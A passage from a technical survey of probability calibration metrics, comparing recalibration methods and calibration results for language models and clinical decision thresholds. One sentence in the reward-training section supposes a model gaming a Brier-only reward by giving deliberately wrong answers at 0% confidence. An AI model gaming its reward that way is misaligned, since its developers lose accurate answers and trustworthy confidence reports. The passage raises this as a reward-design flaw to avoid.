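| Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| ECE | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Brier score | 0.208 | 0.226 |
| NLL | 0.606 | 0.699 |
| NLL after perfect recalibration | 0.602 | 0.583 |

The earlier network has the better original NLL, but the later one is the better choice for someone who plans to recalibrate. In the real experiment, the best temperature rose throughout training, as expected if the network was becoming more overconfident.

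### When temperature scaling makes ECE worse

Temperature scaling is fitted by minimizing NLL, and a single temperature can't correct different errors at different confidence levels. Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2019), in *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration*, found that temperature scaling sometimes raised equal-count ECE, usually in networks that were already fairly well calibrated.

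Suppose a two-class model gives half its predictions a confidence of 0.99, where the true rate is 0.97, and the other half a confidence of 0.70, which is correct. The temperature with the lowest NLL is about 1.23. It lowers 0.99 to 0.976, which is closer to the true rate, but also lowers 0.70 to 0.665, which makes those predictions underconfident.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.010 | 0.021 |
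| Brier score | 0.1198 | 0.1202 |
| NLL | 0.379 | 0.375 |

NLL improves because it is very sensitive to errors in probabilities near 1. ECE and the Brier score both get worse, so the two proper scores, NLL and Brier, give opposite results on whether recalibration helped. Patel and colleagues suggest choosing the temperature with the lowest calibration error on a validation set instead. In this example, that would distort the predictions at 0.70 less but leave more of the overconfidence at 0.99, which is sensible only if small errors near certainty don't matter much.

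### CalArena

The 2017 study covered 19 classifiers. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing one dataset with one trained model. The researchers fit every recalibration method to the model's predictions on a validation set and score the results on a separate test set.

The largest group has 832 experiments, which test eight types of model on 104 two-class tabular datasets. The models include logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees and two neural networks. Another 314 two-class experiments use newer tabular models. The rest cover image classification, including eight ImageNet networks, and tabular data with more than two classes.

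The researchers mainly measure how much recalibration improves a model's Brier score. To combine results from many datasets, they calculate each method's win rate, which is the share of its competitors that it beats in an experiment. The unrecalibrated model counts as a competitor. With 20 entries, a method that beats 12 of the other 19 has a win rate of 0.63. They average win rates over experiments and, where there are enough datasets, estimate the uncertainty of the average by resampling whole datasets.

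A win rate doesn't measure the size of each win, so the researchers also report average improvements. Across the 832 experiments, Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, improved the mean Brier score by 0.0016 when applied directly to probabilities. Yet its win rate was below the unrecalibrated model's, so a few large gains must have raised its average.

### First on ECE and last on Brier

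The table gives average improvements across the 832 experiments for five of the 19 methods, with 95% confidence intervals. Negative numbers mean the metric got worse. Quadratic scaling, which had the best mean Brier score, adds a squared term to Platt scaling.

| Method | Brier score | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.0036 ± 0.0039 | 0.013 ± 0.024 | 0.009 ± 0.006 |
| Venn-Abers | 0.0028 ± 0.0040 | 0.016 ± 0.024 | 0.014 ± 0.007 |
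| Temperature scaling | 0.0024 ± 0.0039 | 0.013 ± 0.022 | 0.007 ± 0.006 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0023 ± 0.0043 | −0.162 ± 0.167 | 0.018 ± 0.007 |
| Equal-count histogram binning | −0.0044 ± 0.0049 | −0.125 ± 0.160 | 0.024 ± 0.007 |

Equal-count histogram binning ranked first of the 20 entries on ECE and last on the Brier score. It also lowered accuracy by 0.57 percentage points, more than any other method. The top five methods on ECE, which all replace a smooth range of predictions with steps, ranked 20th, 15th, 19th, 16th and 12th on the Brier score.

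The histogram method lost refinement, which accounts for this pattern. It used ten bins, so it reduced each model's predictions to at most ten values. ECE may also favour such methods because noise inflates their estimates less. Ten values fill at most ten of the 15 bins that Berta and colleagues used for ECE, and each value covers many cases.

The confidence intervals for the methods' average effects on the Brier score are wide, and all 19 include zero. These models were fairly well calibrated to begin with. Histogram binning produced a large improvement in ECE, well outside the margin of error, but no detectable improvement in the Brier score and possibly a loss.

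In a more extreme example, equal-count histogram binning lowered the top-label ECE of the eight ImageNet networks by 0.028 on average, but their accuracy fell by 74 percentage points. With 1,000 equally common classes and ten bins, the top bin for each class holds a tenth of all images, but only a thousandth of the images belong to that class, so the observed rate in that bin is at most 1%. When a network correctly gives a class a probability of 0.99, binning replaces it with about 0.01. The average image falls in the top bin for 100 different classes, which all get almost the same probability. The recalibrated model is therefore nearly always wrong, but its confidence is also very low, so its ECE is small.

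The measured effect of histogram binning depends on the version of ECE used. *h-calibration* (2025) compares 21 recalibration methods by their average error relative to no recalibration. Histogram binning cut one version of ECE by 20% and a smoothed version by 4%, but it raised ECE with equal-count bins by 14%. Temperature scaling cut all three by more than half. Most of the 21 methods lowered accuracy.

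### Why isotonic regression has a poor log loss

Isotonic regression improved the mean Brier score by 0.0023 across the 832 experiments but worsened the mean NLL by 0.162. The interval for the change in NLL runs from a worsening of 0.329 to an improvement of 0.004, so the effect varies a lot between datasets. The likely cause is that isotonic regression can predict probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which give an infinite NLL when they are wrong. The published averages are finite, so the calculation must have capped this penalty.

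Suppose the 200 held-out cases with the lowest predictions all turn out negative, although the true rate for such cases is 0.5%. Isotonic regression then gives similar cases a probability of 0. Compared with predicting 0.5%, this raises their expected Brier score by only 0.000025, but it raises their expected NLL by about 0.05 if probabilities are floored at $10^{-7}$ (a maximum penalty of 16.1 per case).

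Two variants of isotonic regression in the same benchmark help separate this problem from the loss of refinement. Centred isotonic regression joins the steps with sloping lines, so it keeps most predictions distinct, but it can still output 0 and 1. Its mean improvement in Brier score was larger, at 0.0030, but it worsened NLL by the same 0.162.

The Venn-Abers method avoids predicted probabilities of zero. For each new case, it fits isotonic regression twice, once with the outcome set to 0 and once with it set to 1, and combines the resulting probabilities, $p_0$ and $p_1$, into $p_1/(1 - p_0 + p_1)$. If a new case scores below 20 held-out cases that were all negative, $p_0$ is 0 and $p_1$ is 1/21, so the final probability is 1/22, or about 0.045, instead of zero. The method improved mean NLL by 0.016, the fourth-best result. Since it uses the same underlying fit as plain isotonic regression,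 most of the increase in NLL under the plain version does seem to come from extreme predictions.

### Agreement depends on how much there is to fix

The metrics agreed better on images. The table gives Spearman correlations between rankings of the 20 entries, calculated from the benchmark's published averages.

| Experiments | Brier and ECE | Brier and NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 832 two-class tabular, older models | −0.35 | 0.47 |
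| 314 two-class tabular, newer models | −0.12 | 0.75 |
| 20 multiclass image | 0.84 | 0.74 |

The image networks were badly calibrated, and the best method lowered their ECE by 0.089 on average, a gain large enough to appear on every metric. On the tabular data, most gains in Brier score were below 0.004, so small losses of refinement were enough to reverse the rankings. Nixon and colleagues' rankings of recalibration techniques on a single network may have differed for the same reason.

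In the image experiments, structured matrix scaling performed best on all three metrics. It has as many parameters as matrix scaling, but penalises large values according to the number of classes and held-out cases. It improved the Brier score by 0.052, compared with 0.041 for temperature scaling, while ordinary matrix scaling worsened it by 0.101. Guo and colleagues concluded in 2017 that simple corrections work best. The newer results suggest that complex corrections failed because they overfitted the held-out data, and that suitable penalties largely prevent this.

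### Ensembles and JUCAL

Recalibration is a less clean test when a method can adjust several models before combining them. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of applying temperature scaling to ensembles of 5 and 50 text classifiers and to ensembles of image classifiers. "Pool-then-calibrate" averages the members' probabilities and then rescales the average. "Calibrate-then-pool" rescales every member with the same temperature and then averages the results.

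Their own method adds a second constant. If member $m$ has raw scores $f_m$ and the average of all the members' scores is $\bar{f}$, the final probabilities are

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\bar{f} + c_2 f_m}{c_1}\right).$$

The constant $c_1$ is a temperature, and $c_2$ increases or reduces the disagreement between members. The researchers choose both to minimise NLL on held-out data.

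JUCAL had the best results overall. Calibrate-then-pool came second on the metrics other than ECE, including NLL and the Brier score, but was one of the worst methods on ECE. Heiss and colleagues treat this as a weakness of ECE, since a model that ignores its inputs can have an ECE of zero. They accept that a very high ECE indicates inaccurate probabilities.

Another possible explanation is that the ECE is right, because averaging several calibrated models can produce an underconfident one. Suppose the true rate is either 0.9 or 0.1 in every case. Each of two models predicts this rate correctly on a different half of the cases and predicts 0.5 on the other half, where it can't distinguish the outcomes. Their average is then 0.7 or 0.3 on every case.

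| | Each model alone | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.170 | 0.130 |
| NLL | 0.509 | 0.441 |

The average is more useful than either model but is badly calibrated. Changing 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.1 would lower the Brier score further, to 0.09. A high ECE is useful here because it shows that a second recalibration would help.

An ensemble method that changes the members before averaging can improve refinement, because it is not a function of one fixed output. On SetFit, a text dataset with three classes, pool-then-calibrate lowered the NLL of an ensemble of five from 0.547 to 0.543, while JUCAL lowered it to 0.497. Average accuracy as more of the least certain cases were excluded stayed at 0.892 with pool-then-calibrate and rose to 0.924 with JUCAL. JUCAL therefore also improved how well the ensemble's uncertainty separated correct answers from wrong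 ones, so calibration alone can't explain its reduction in NLL.

### Judging methods by improvement in a proper score

Berta and colleagues argue that recalibration methods can be ranked by how much they improve a proper score, without estimating calibration error, which is hard to do. This works because all the methods start from the same model. The improvement is easy to compute, and any refinement a method loses reduces it. Berta and colleagues report ECE only as a diagnostic.

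This is a better criterion than ECE for choosing a recalibration method, and the histogram results are strong evidence for it. It still requires choosing a proper score, and Berta and colleagues chose the Brier score because NLL can be infinite. On the 832 tabular experiments, isotonic regression does modestly well under the Brier score but ranks last under NLL.

The criterion also covers the full probability vector, but someone who uses only the top answer and its confidence may not care how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings could change for top-label calibration. They also ran every method with fixed settings, although some would probably do better with tuning.

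The size of an improvement doesn't show how much miscalibration remains. Suppose recalibration lowers the Brier scores of two models by 0.010 each without affecting refinement. If the calibration part of the score was 0.011 for the first model and 0.050 for the second, then 0.001 and 0.040 remain, which correspond to RMSCEs of about 0.03 and 0.20. A person deciding whether to trust the second model's probabilities needs an estimate of the remaining error, which is difficult to measure from a finite test set.

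## Calibration measurements of language models

The models in those benchmarks assigned a probability to every class. A language model that answers an open question only produces text, so researchers must choose how to get a confidence from it. Their choice limits which of the five metrics they can use.

### Three sources of confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a question lists its answers as A to D, the probabilities of the four letters can be used like the output of a classifier. Token probabilities cannot be used this way for open questions, because the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington".

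A simpler method is to ask the model to write a percentage after its answer. The percentage applies only to that answer, so it can't be used to compute the multiclass Brier score or NLL.

The third method is to ask the same question many times and use the share of responses that agree with the most common answer as the model's confidence. This takes a lot of computation, and it can mislead when a question has many right answers. A model asked to name any composite number below 100 might give ten different answers, all correct.

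| Source | ECE, RMSCE, MCE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of listed options | Yes | Top answer or all options | Yes |
| Stated percentage | Yes | Top answer only | Infinite if a stated 100% is wrong |
| Agreement between answers | Yes | Top answer or all answers seen | Infinite if the answers all agree and are wrong |

Infinite NLL values are a practical problem when models state their confidence as percentages. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, tested OpenAI's o1 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model got 96.4% right and stated 100% confidence in nearly every answer. Its RMSCE was 0.04 and its Brier score would be about 0.036, but its NLL would be infinite. Clipping the probabilities would make the NLL about 0.25 with a floor of 0.001 and 1.24 with a floor of $10^{-15}$, so the result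 would depend mostly on the floor.

### Early results from token probabilities

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They reported ECE with ten equal-count bins, and also RMSCE, which they considered better motivated in theory but less widely used. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with model size. Calibration got much worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

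For open questions, the model wrote an answer, then was shown that answer and asked whether it was true or false. The probability it gave to "true" served as its confidence. These judgements were scored with the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, because some methods were better at separating them but worse calibrated.

They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The table gives results for the 52-billion-parameter model after training on trivia questions only. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model got right has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it does not measure calibration.

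| Task | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 |

The model separated successes from failures best in arithmetic, but its Brier score for arithmetic was the worst of the three tasks. After the model was trained on more tasks, including arithmetic, its arithmetic Brier score fell to 0.042 while its AUROC rose only to 0.987, so the original Brier score was probably poor mostly because of miscalibration.

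Kadavath and colleagues warned that Brier scores can look good when nearly every answer is wrong, for the same reason they look good when a disease is rare.

### Humanity's Last Exam

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced 2,500 difficult academic questions. They tested candidate questions on leading models and generally rejected those the models could answer, so low scores were partly by design. Each model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and another model checks whether the answer is right. In a UK government version of the test, the checker records a missing confidence as 100%.

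The benchmark reports RMSCE, using code by Hendrycks and colleagues. A copy of the function appears in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*. It sorts the answers by confidence and cuts the list into bins of 100, but the loop stops one bin early. For 2,500 answers, the formula is therefore

$$\sqrt{\sum_{b=1}^{24} \frac{100}{2500}\,(\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b)^2},$$

which leaves out the 100 most confident answers.

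Published figures suggest that the benchmark's own code also leaves out a bin. RMSCE over all the answers can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Han and colleagues report an average confidence of 93% and an accuracy of 8% for o1, a difference of 0.85, but an RMSCE of only 0.83. If the gap is the same in every bin, leaving out one bin in 25 multiplies it by $\sqrt{0.96} = 0.98$, which gives 0.83. The omission has little effect on errors of this size. Sampling noise also has little effect, since the standard error in a bin of 100 is at most 0.05.

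The table gives results from 2025 and 2026, with calibration errors converted from percentages. The figures for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini come from Phan and colleagues. Those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 come from the version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The rest are from the November 2026 leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, with model names from Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

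| Model | Accuracy | RMSCE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 2.7% | 0.89 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 0.83 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI, text questions only) | 13.4% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 21.6% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 25.3% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36.2% | 0.47 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44.3% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 46.4% | 0.51 |
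| Top leaderboard entry | 54.8% | 0.39 |

### How accuracy changes the calibration error

Calibration error on this benchmark falls as accuracy rises, with a correlation of −0.83 across the 53 leaderboard entries that have both figures. Some of this fall would happen even if models never got better at recognising their mistakes. For example, if a model states 90% confidence on every question, and a later version does the same but gets many more right, calibration error falls because accuracy is closer to 90%.

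| | 8% accuracy | 74% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, RMSCE and MCE | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.746 | 0.218 |
| NLL | 2.13 | 0.68 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All five metrics are much better for the later version, although neither version's confidence helps identify which answers are wrong. The later version is better calibrated, but that doesn't mean its confidence better distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

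Correcting the questions can have the same effect. *HLE-Verified* (2026) presents a revised version of the benchmark with 1,143 corrected questions. On these questions, the corrections raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 19% to 49% and lowered its calibration error by nearly the same amount, from 0.74 to 0.45.

A model can also lower its error by stating lower confidence on everything. Han and colleagues checked for this by replacing each model's stated confidence with a random number from 0 to 100.

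| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | RMSCE | RMSCE with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The o3 model had by far the lowest error of the four, but it was not significantly better than random numbers. The order reversed on the easy GSM8K problems, where o3 was right 96.7% of the time but its stated confidence averaged only 84%. Its error there was 0.24, compared with 0.04 for o1. Asking o3 to explain its confidence cut its error to 0.09 without changing its accuracy much, so the result also depends on the prompt.

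Comparing models with equal accuracy removes one of these problems. Two leaderboard entries have accuracies of about 46.5% but calibration errors of 0.20 and 0.51. The second is Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and its error is about what a model with that accuracy would get by stating 98% confidence every time. The first model's average confidence was at most about 70%, so it was less overconfident. We can't tell from these errors whether it was also better at spotting its own mistakes, because a model could get an even lower error by stating 46% confidence on every question.

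### What the Brier score adds

The Brier score includes a refinement term, so it can reward a model for separating its right answers from its wrong ones, but this term also depends on accuracy. Suppose one model is right 8% of the time and always states 8% confidence. Another states 95% confidence on 70% of its answers and 25% on the rest, and it is right at those rates, so its accuracy is 74%.

| | Always states 8% | States 95% or 25% |
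|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.074 | 0.090 |
| Brier score divided by that of a constant forecast | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.88 |

The second model is more accurate and its confidence is much more informative, but its Brier score is worse because its outcomes are harder to predict than those of a model that almost always fails. Ferrer and Ramos recommend correcting for this by dividing each model's Brier score by the score it would get if it always stated its own accuracy as its confidence.

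*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model is always wrong and always assigns its answers 0% confidence. Its calibration error and Brier score are both zero, so a report of either metric also needs to include the model's accuracy.

### Training with a Brier-based reward

The same problem arises when developers use the Brier score to train models. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good outputs. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which does not penalize guessing. If the reward were the negative Brier score alone, a model could get the best possible reward by giving answers certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in them.

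Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the two. For a stated confidence $q$ and an outcome $a$ of 1 or 0, their reward is

$$a - (q-a)^2.$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$, the expected reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. This is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

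They argue that the calibration term must be bounded, which rules out the logarithmic score. The table gives the expected reward when the stated confidence is accurate.

| Probability that the answer is right | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness minus NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic term, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right scores higher by giving an answer that is certainly wrong. The argument is strongest when correctness and calibration have equal weight. If a right answer earned 10 points instead of 1, this would happen only when the best answer had less than about a 0.01% chance of being right, which would rarely matter in practice.

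Damani and colleagues used their method, RLCR, to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that many questions were hard or impossible to answer. The comparison methods all use a model trained on correctness alone and differ in where the confidence comes from.

| Training and source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
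|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, stated percentage | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Correctness only, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| RLCR, stated percentage | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

The first row shows the scores a model would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer. Always stating 63% instead would lower its ECE to zero and its Brier score to 0.233. A constant confidence could therefore achieve most of RLCR's improvement in Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21. The rest comes from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which the rise in AUROC also reflects.

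Token probabilities had the highest AUROC in the table but nearly the worst ECE and Brier score. They were useful for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, but their values did not match the model's accuracy, which recalibration might fix.

On six other datasets, RLCR averaged 0.21 for both ECE and Brier score, compared with 0.46 for both when training on correctness alone. The gain came mostly from the reward, not from extra reasoning about uncertainty. On HotpotQA, prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while an RLCR model without that analysis reached 0.09.

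In a second experiment, on mathematics, RLCR and the separate classifier both had an ECE of 0.10. The classifier had the better Brier score (0.15 against 0.17) and AUROC (0.78 against 0.67), so ECE did not reflect the difference in how well they identified wrong answers. Another version of RLCR was first trained to imitate written examples of uncertainty analysis. On datasets outside mathematics, it had the best ECE (0.18) and Brier score (0.24) of all the methods but the lowest accuracy, at 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR.

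Later work has kept the Brier score. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same difference between correctness and Brier score and adds confidence expressed during the reasoning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends RLCR to several possible answers at once. *ConfTuner* (2025) instead fine-tunes models on a version of the Brier score for the tokens that express confidence, and includes a proof that the best strategy is to put all the probability on the percentage closest to the true chance of being right.

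*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) discusses a related reward for models that choose from a fixed list. The model picks option $k$ with probability $p_k$ and receives $y_k - p_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. The expected change from one training step is proportional to

$$\sum_k p_k\,(y_k - p_k)\,\nabla \ln p_k = \sum_k (y_k - p_k)\,\nabla p_k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla \sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2,$$

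where $\nabla$ is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase. On average, this reward therefore trains the model to lower its multiclass Brier score, even though each step uses only the result for the option it picked.

### Recent models on more than one metric

Overconfidence persists in newer models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that the average stated confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was about 98%, while its accuracy was about 82%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence it needed was easy to find. GPT-5.6-sol's gap of 0.16 is small compared with the early results on Humanity's Last Exam, but the same average confidence at 8% accuracy would give a gap of 0.90.

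*ConfidenceBench* (2026) ranks fifteen models by Brier score. The best two scored between 0.102 and 0.105, about the same as a human tester. Five scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence. Models were often underconfident on questions designed to be unknowable, where they stated 25% confidence but were right far more often. On spatial and word-lookup questions, some were severely overconfident. Averaging over all questions combines these opposite errors, so the results for each question type are more useful for deciding when to trust a model.

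The metrics' results conflict most clearly in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), in which a model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometry and analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved only nine (10%).

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
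| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.513, and the RMSCE calculated from the table is 0.517. The MCE is 0.90, but it comes from a single conjecture. The Brier score of 0.351 is worse than the 0.25 for stating 50% every time, and far worse than the 0.093 for always stating 10%. Yet the AUROC is 0.714, and trying only the 26 conjectures rated 0.70 or higher would have found six of the nine that the model could resolve. This advantage over random ranking is uncertain because there were so few successes, and none of the three calibration errors measures ranking.

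## Evidence from decisions made with predicted probabilities

ECE, RMSCE and MCE measure gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, whether or not those gaps change a decision. They still put an upper bound on how much someone can lose by using a model's probabilities as if they were calibrated.

### The most a gap can cost

Suppose every payoff $u$ lies between 0 and 1. If the event has probability $q$, action $a$ has the expected payoff

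$$V_a(q) = q\,u(a, 1) + (1-q)\,u(a, 0).$$

This is a straight line in $q$ with a slope between −1 and 1, so a change in the probability changes the expected payoff by at most the same amount.

A person sees the forecast $p$ and picks $a$, the best action if $p$ is right. The true rate is $q$, for which the best action is $b$. The person's loss is

$$V_b(q) - V_a(q) = [V_b(q) - V_b(p)] + [V_b(p) - V_a(p)] + [V_a(p) - V_a(q)].$$

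The first and third brackets are each at most $|p - q|$. The middle one can't be positive, because $a$ is the best action at $p$. The loss is therefore at most $2|p - q|$. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) credits this bound to *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023).

The loss can come close to this limit. Suppose someone earns 1 for guessing correctly whether an event will happen and 0 for guessing wrongly. If the forecast is 0.51 and the true rate is 0.40, they guess that it will happen and are right 40% of the time instead of 60%, an average loss of 0.20. The gap between the forecast and the true rate is 0.11, so the limit is 0.22.

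Averaging over all forecasts gives a limit for each metric. The last two rows use the relations between the calibration parts and RMSCE from earlier sections.

| Metric | Limit on the loss from trusting the forecasts |
|---|---|
| ECE | Average loss at most 2 × ECE |
| RMSCE | Average loss at most 2 × RMSCE |
| MCE | Loss at any single forecast at most 2 × MCE |
| Calibration part of Brier, $K_B$ | Average loss at most $2\sqrt{K_B}$ |
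| Calibration part of NLL, $K_N$ | Average loss at most $\sqrt{2K_N}$ |

The limit is proportional to the difference between the best and worst payoffs. If they differ by £1,000, an ECE of 0.02 limits the average loss to £40 per decision. Total Brier scores and NLLs give much weaker limits because they include refinement as well as calibration error. A Brier score of 0.14 could in principle be all calibration error, so with the same payoffs it limits the average loss only to £750 per decision.

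These losses are measured against the decisions of someone who knows the true rate at each forecast. They don't include what a better model could have gained, so a model that always predicts the base rate has no such loss.

The limits also apply only to the true errors, not to binned estimates, because gaps can cancel within a bin. Suppose half the forecasts are 0.48 and the event happens in 80% of those cases, while the other half are 0.52 and it happens in 20%. In a bin from 0.4 to 0.6, the average forecast and the observed rate are both 0.50, so the binned ECE, RMSCE and MCE are all zero. Yet someone who predicts the event only when the forecast is above 0.5 is right 20% of the time, and would be right 80% of the time by doing the opposite.

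### A treatment threshold of 0.10

Suppose a clinic treats everyone whose risk of a disease is at least 0.10. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain what such a threshold implies. The clinic accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so treating a sick patient must do nine times as much good as an unnecessary treatment does harm. Net benefit puts both on one scale:

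$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{sick patients treated}}{n} - \frac{t}{1-t} \times \frac{\text{healthy patients treated}}{n},$$

where $t$ is the threshold and $n$ is the number of patients. At $t = 0.10$, each unnecessary treatment counts as a ninth of a necessary one.

Two models sort 1,000 patients into the same three groups but give them different probabilities.

| Patients | True rate | Model X | Model Y |
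|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Model X is badly overconfident about the highest-risk group, but its predictions are exact for everyone else. Model Y's only error is near the threshold. The next table adds a model that predicts the base rate, 0.172, for everyone.

| | Model X | Model Y | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.060 | 0.022 | 0 |
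| RMSCE | 0.134 | 0.049 | 0 |
| MCE | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.142 |
| NLL | 0.356 | 0.305 | 0.459 |
| Sick patients treated | 160 | 120 | 172 |
| Healthy patients treated | 240 | 80 | 828 |
| Net benefit at 0.10 | 0.133 | 0.111 | 0.080 |

Model X is better for this clinic, although all five metrics rank Y higher. X's error doesn't matter because 0.60 and 0.90 are both far above the treatment threshold of 0.10, so every patient gets the right decision. Model Y leaves the middle group untreated. This spares 160 healthy people unnecessary treatment, which is worth as much as treating about 18 sick patients, but it misses 40 sick patients. The net loss equals about 22 missed patients per 1,000. The base-rate model is perfectly calibrated but does worst, because it leads the clinic to treat everyone.

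Which model is better depends on the threshold. If the treatment were harmful enough to be worthwhile only above a risk of 0.70, X would lead the clinic to treat 200 people whose risk is 0.60. Its net benefit would be −0.067, worse than treating nobody, while with Y the clinic would correctly treat nobody. X leads to wrong treatment decisions at thresholds between 0.60 and 0.90, and Y at thresholds between 0.09 and 0.20.

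### Why the loss is often far below the limit

ECE often overstates how much miscalibration harms any one person who uses the predictions. Hu and Wu give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 0.4 chance of rain on half the days, when the true rate is 0.2, and 0.6 on the rest, when it is 0.8. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 0.5 makes the same choice every day as they would if they knew the true rates.

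A person with a threshold of 0.3 would still take an umbrella too often. Hu and Wu therefore define calibration decision loss (CDL) as the largest average loss over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that

$$\text{ECE}^2 \leq \text{CDL} \leq 2\,\text{ECE} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{RMSCE}^2 \leq \text{CDL} \leq 2\,\text{RMSCE}.$$

The lower limits come from the Brier score. Someone who earns 1 minus the squared error of a stated probability faces a decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. If they repeat the model's forecast instead of stating the outcome's actual frequency given that forecast, they lose exactly RMSCE² on average. The worst-case loss across all decisions with payoffs in that range is therefore at least RMSCE², which is at least ECE².

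These limits are far apart. With an ECE of 0.04, the worst average loss can be anywhere from 0.0016 to 0.08, depending on how the gaps are arranged. Suppose forecasts are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1 and each is 0.1 too high. In the guessing game, only forecasts between 0.5 and 0.6 cause a wrong guess. These are a ninth of the total and lose 0.1 on average, so the average loss is about 0.011, while the upper limit is 0.2. If every forecast were 0.55 and every true rate 0.45, the ECE would be the same but the average loss would be 0.1, nine times as large.

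### A better Brier score and a worse outcome

A proper score averages losses over many decision thresholds, so a model can improve the average while harming a particular user. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, half of all events happen, and a forecaster who always predicts 0 or 1 is right 80% of the time. This forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 for always predicting 0.5.

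A user can bet that an event will happen, which wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, or that it won't, which wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. The first bet is better whenever the event's probability is above 0.1. With a constant forecast of 0.5, the user always bets that the event will happen and earns 0.40 per event on average. With the forecaster that has the better Brier score, the user earns only 0.30, because they bet against the events given a probability of 0, and 20% of those events happen.

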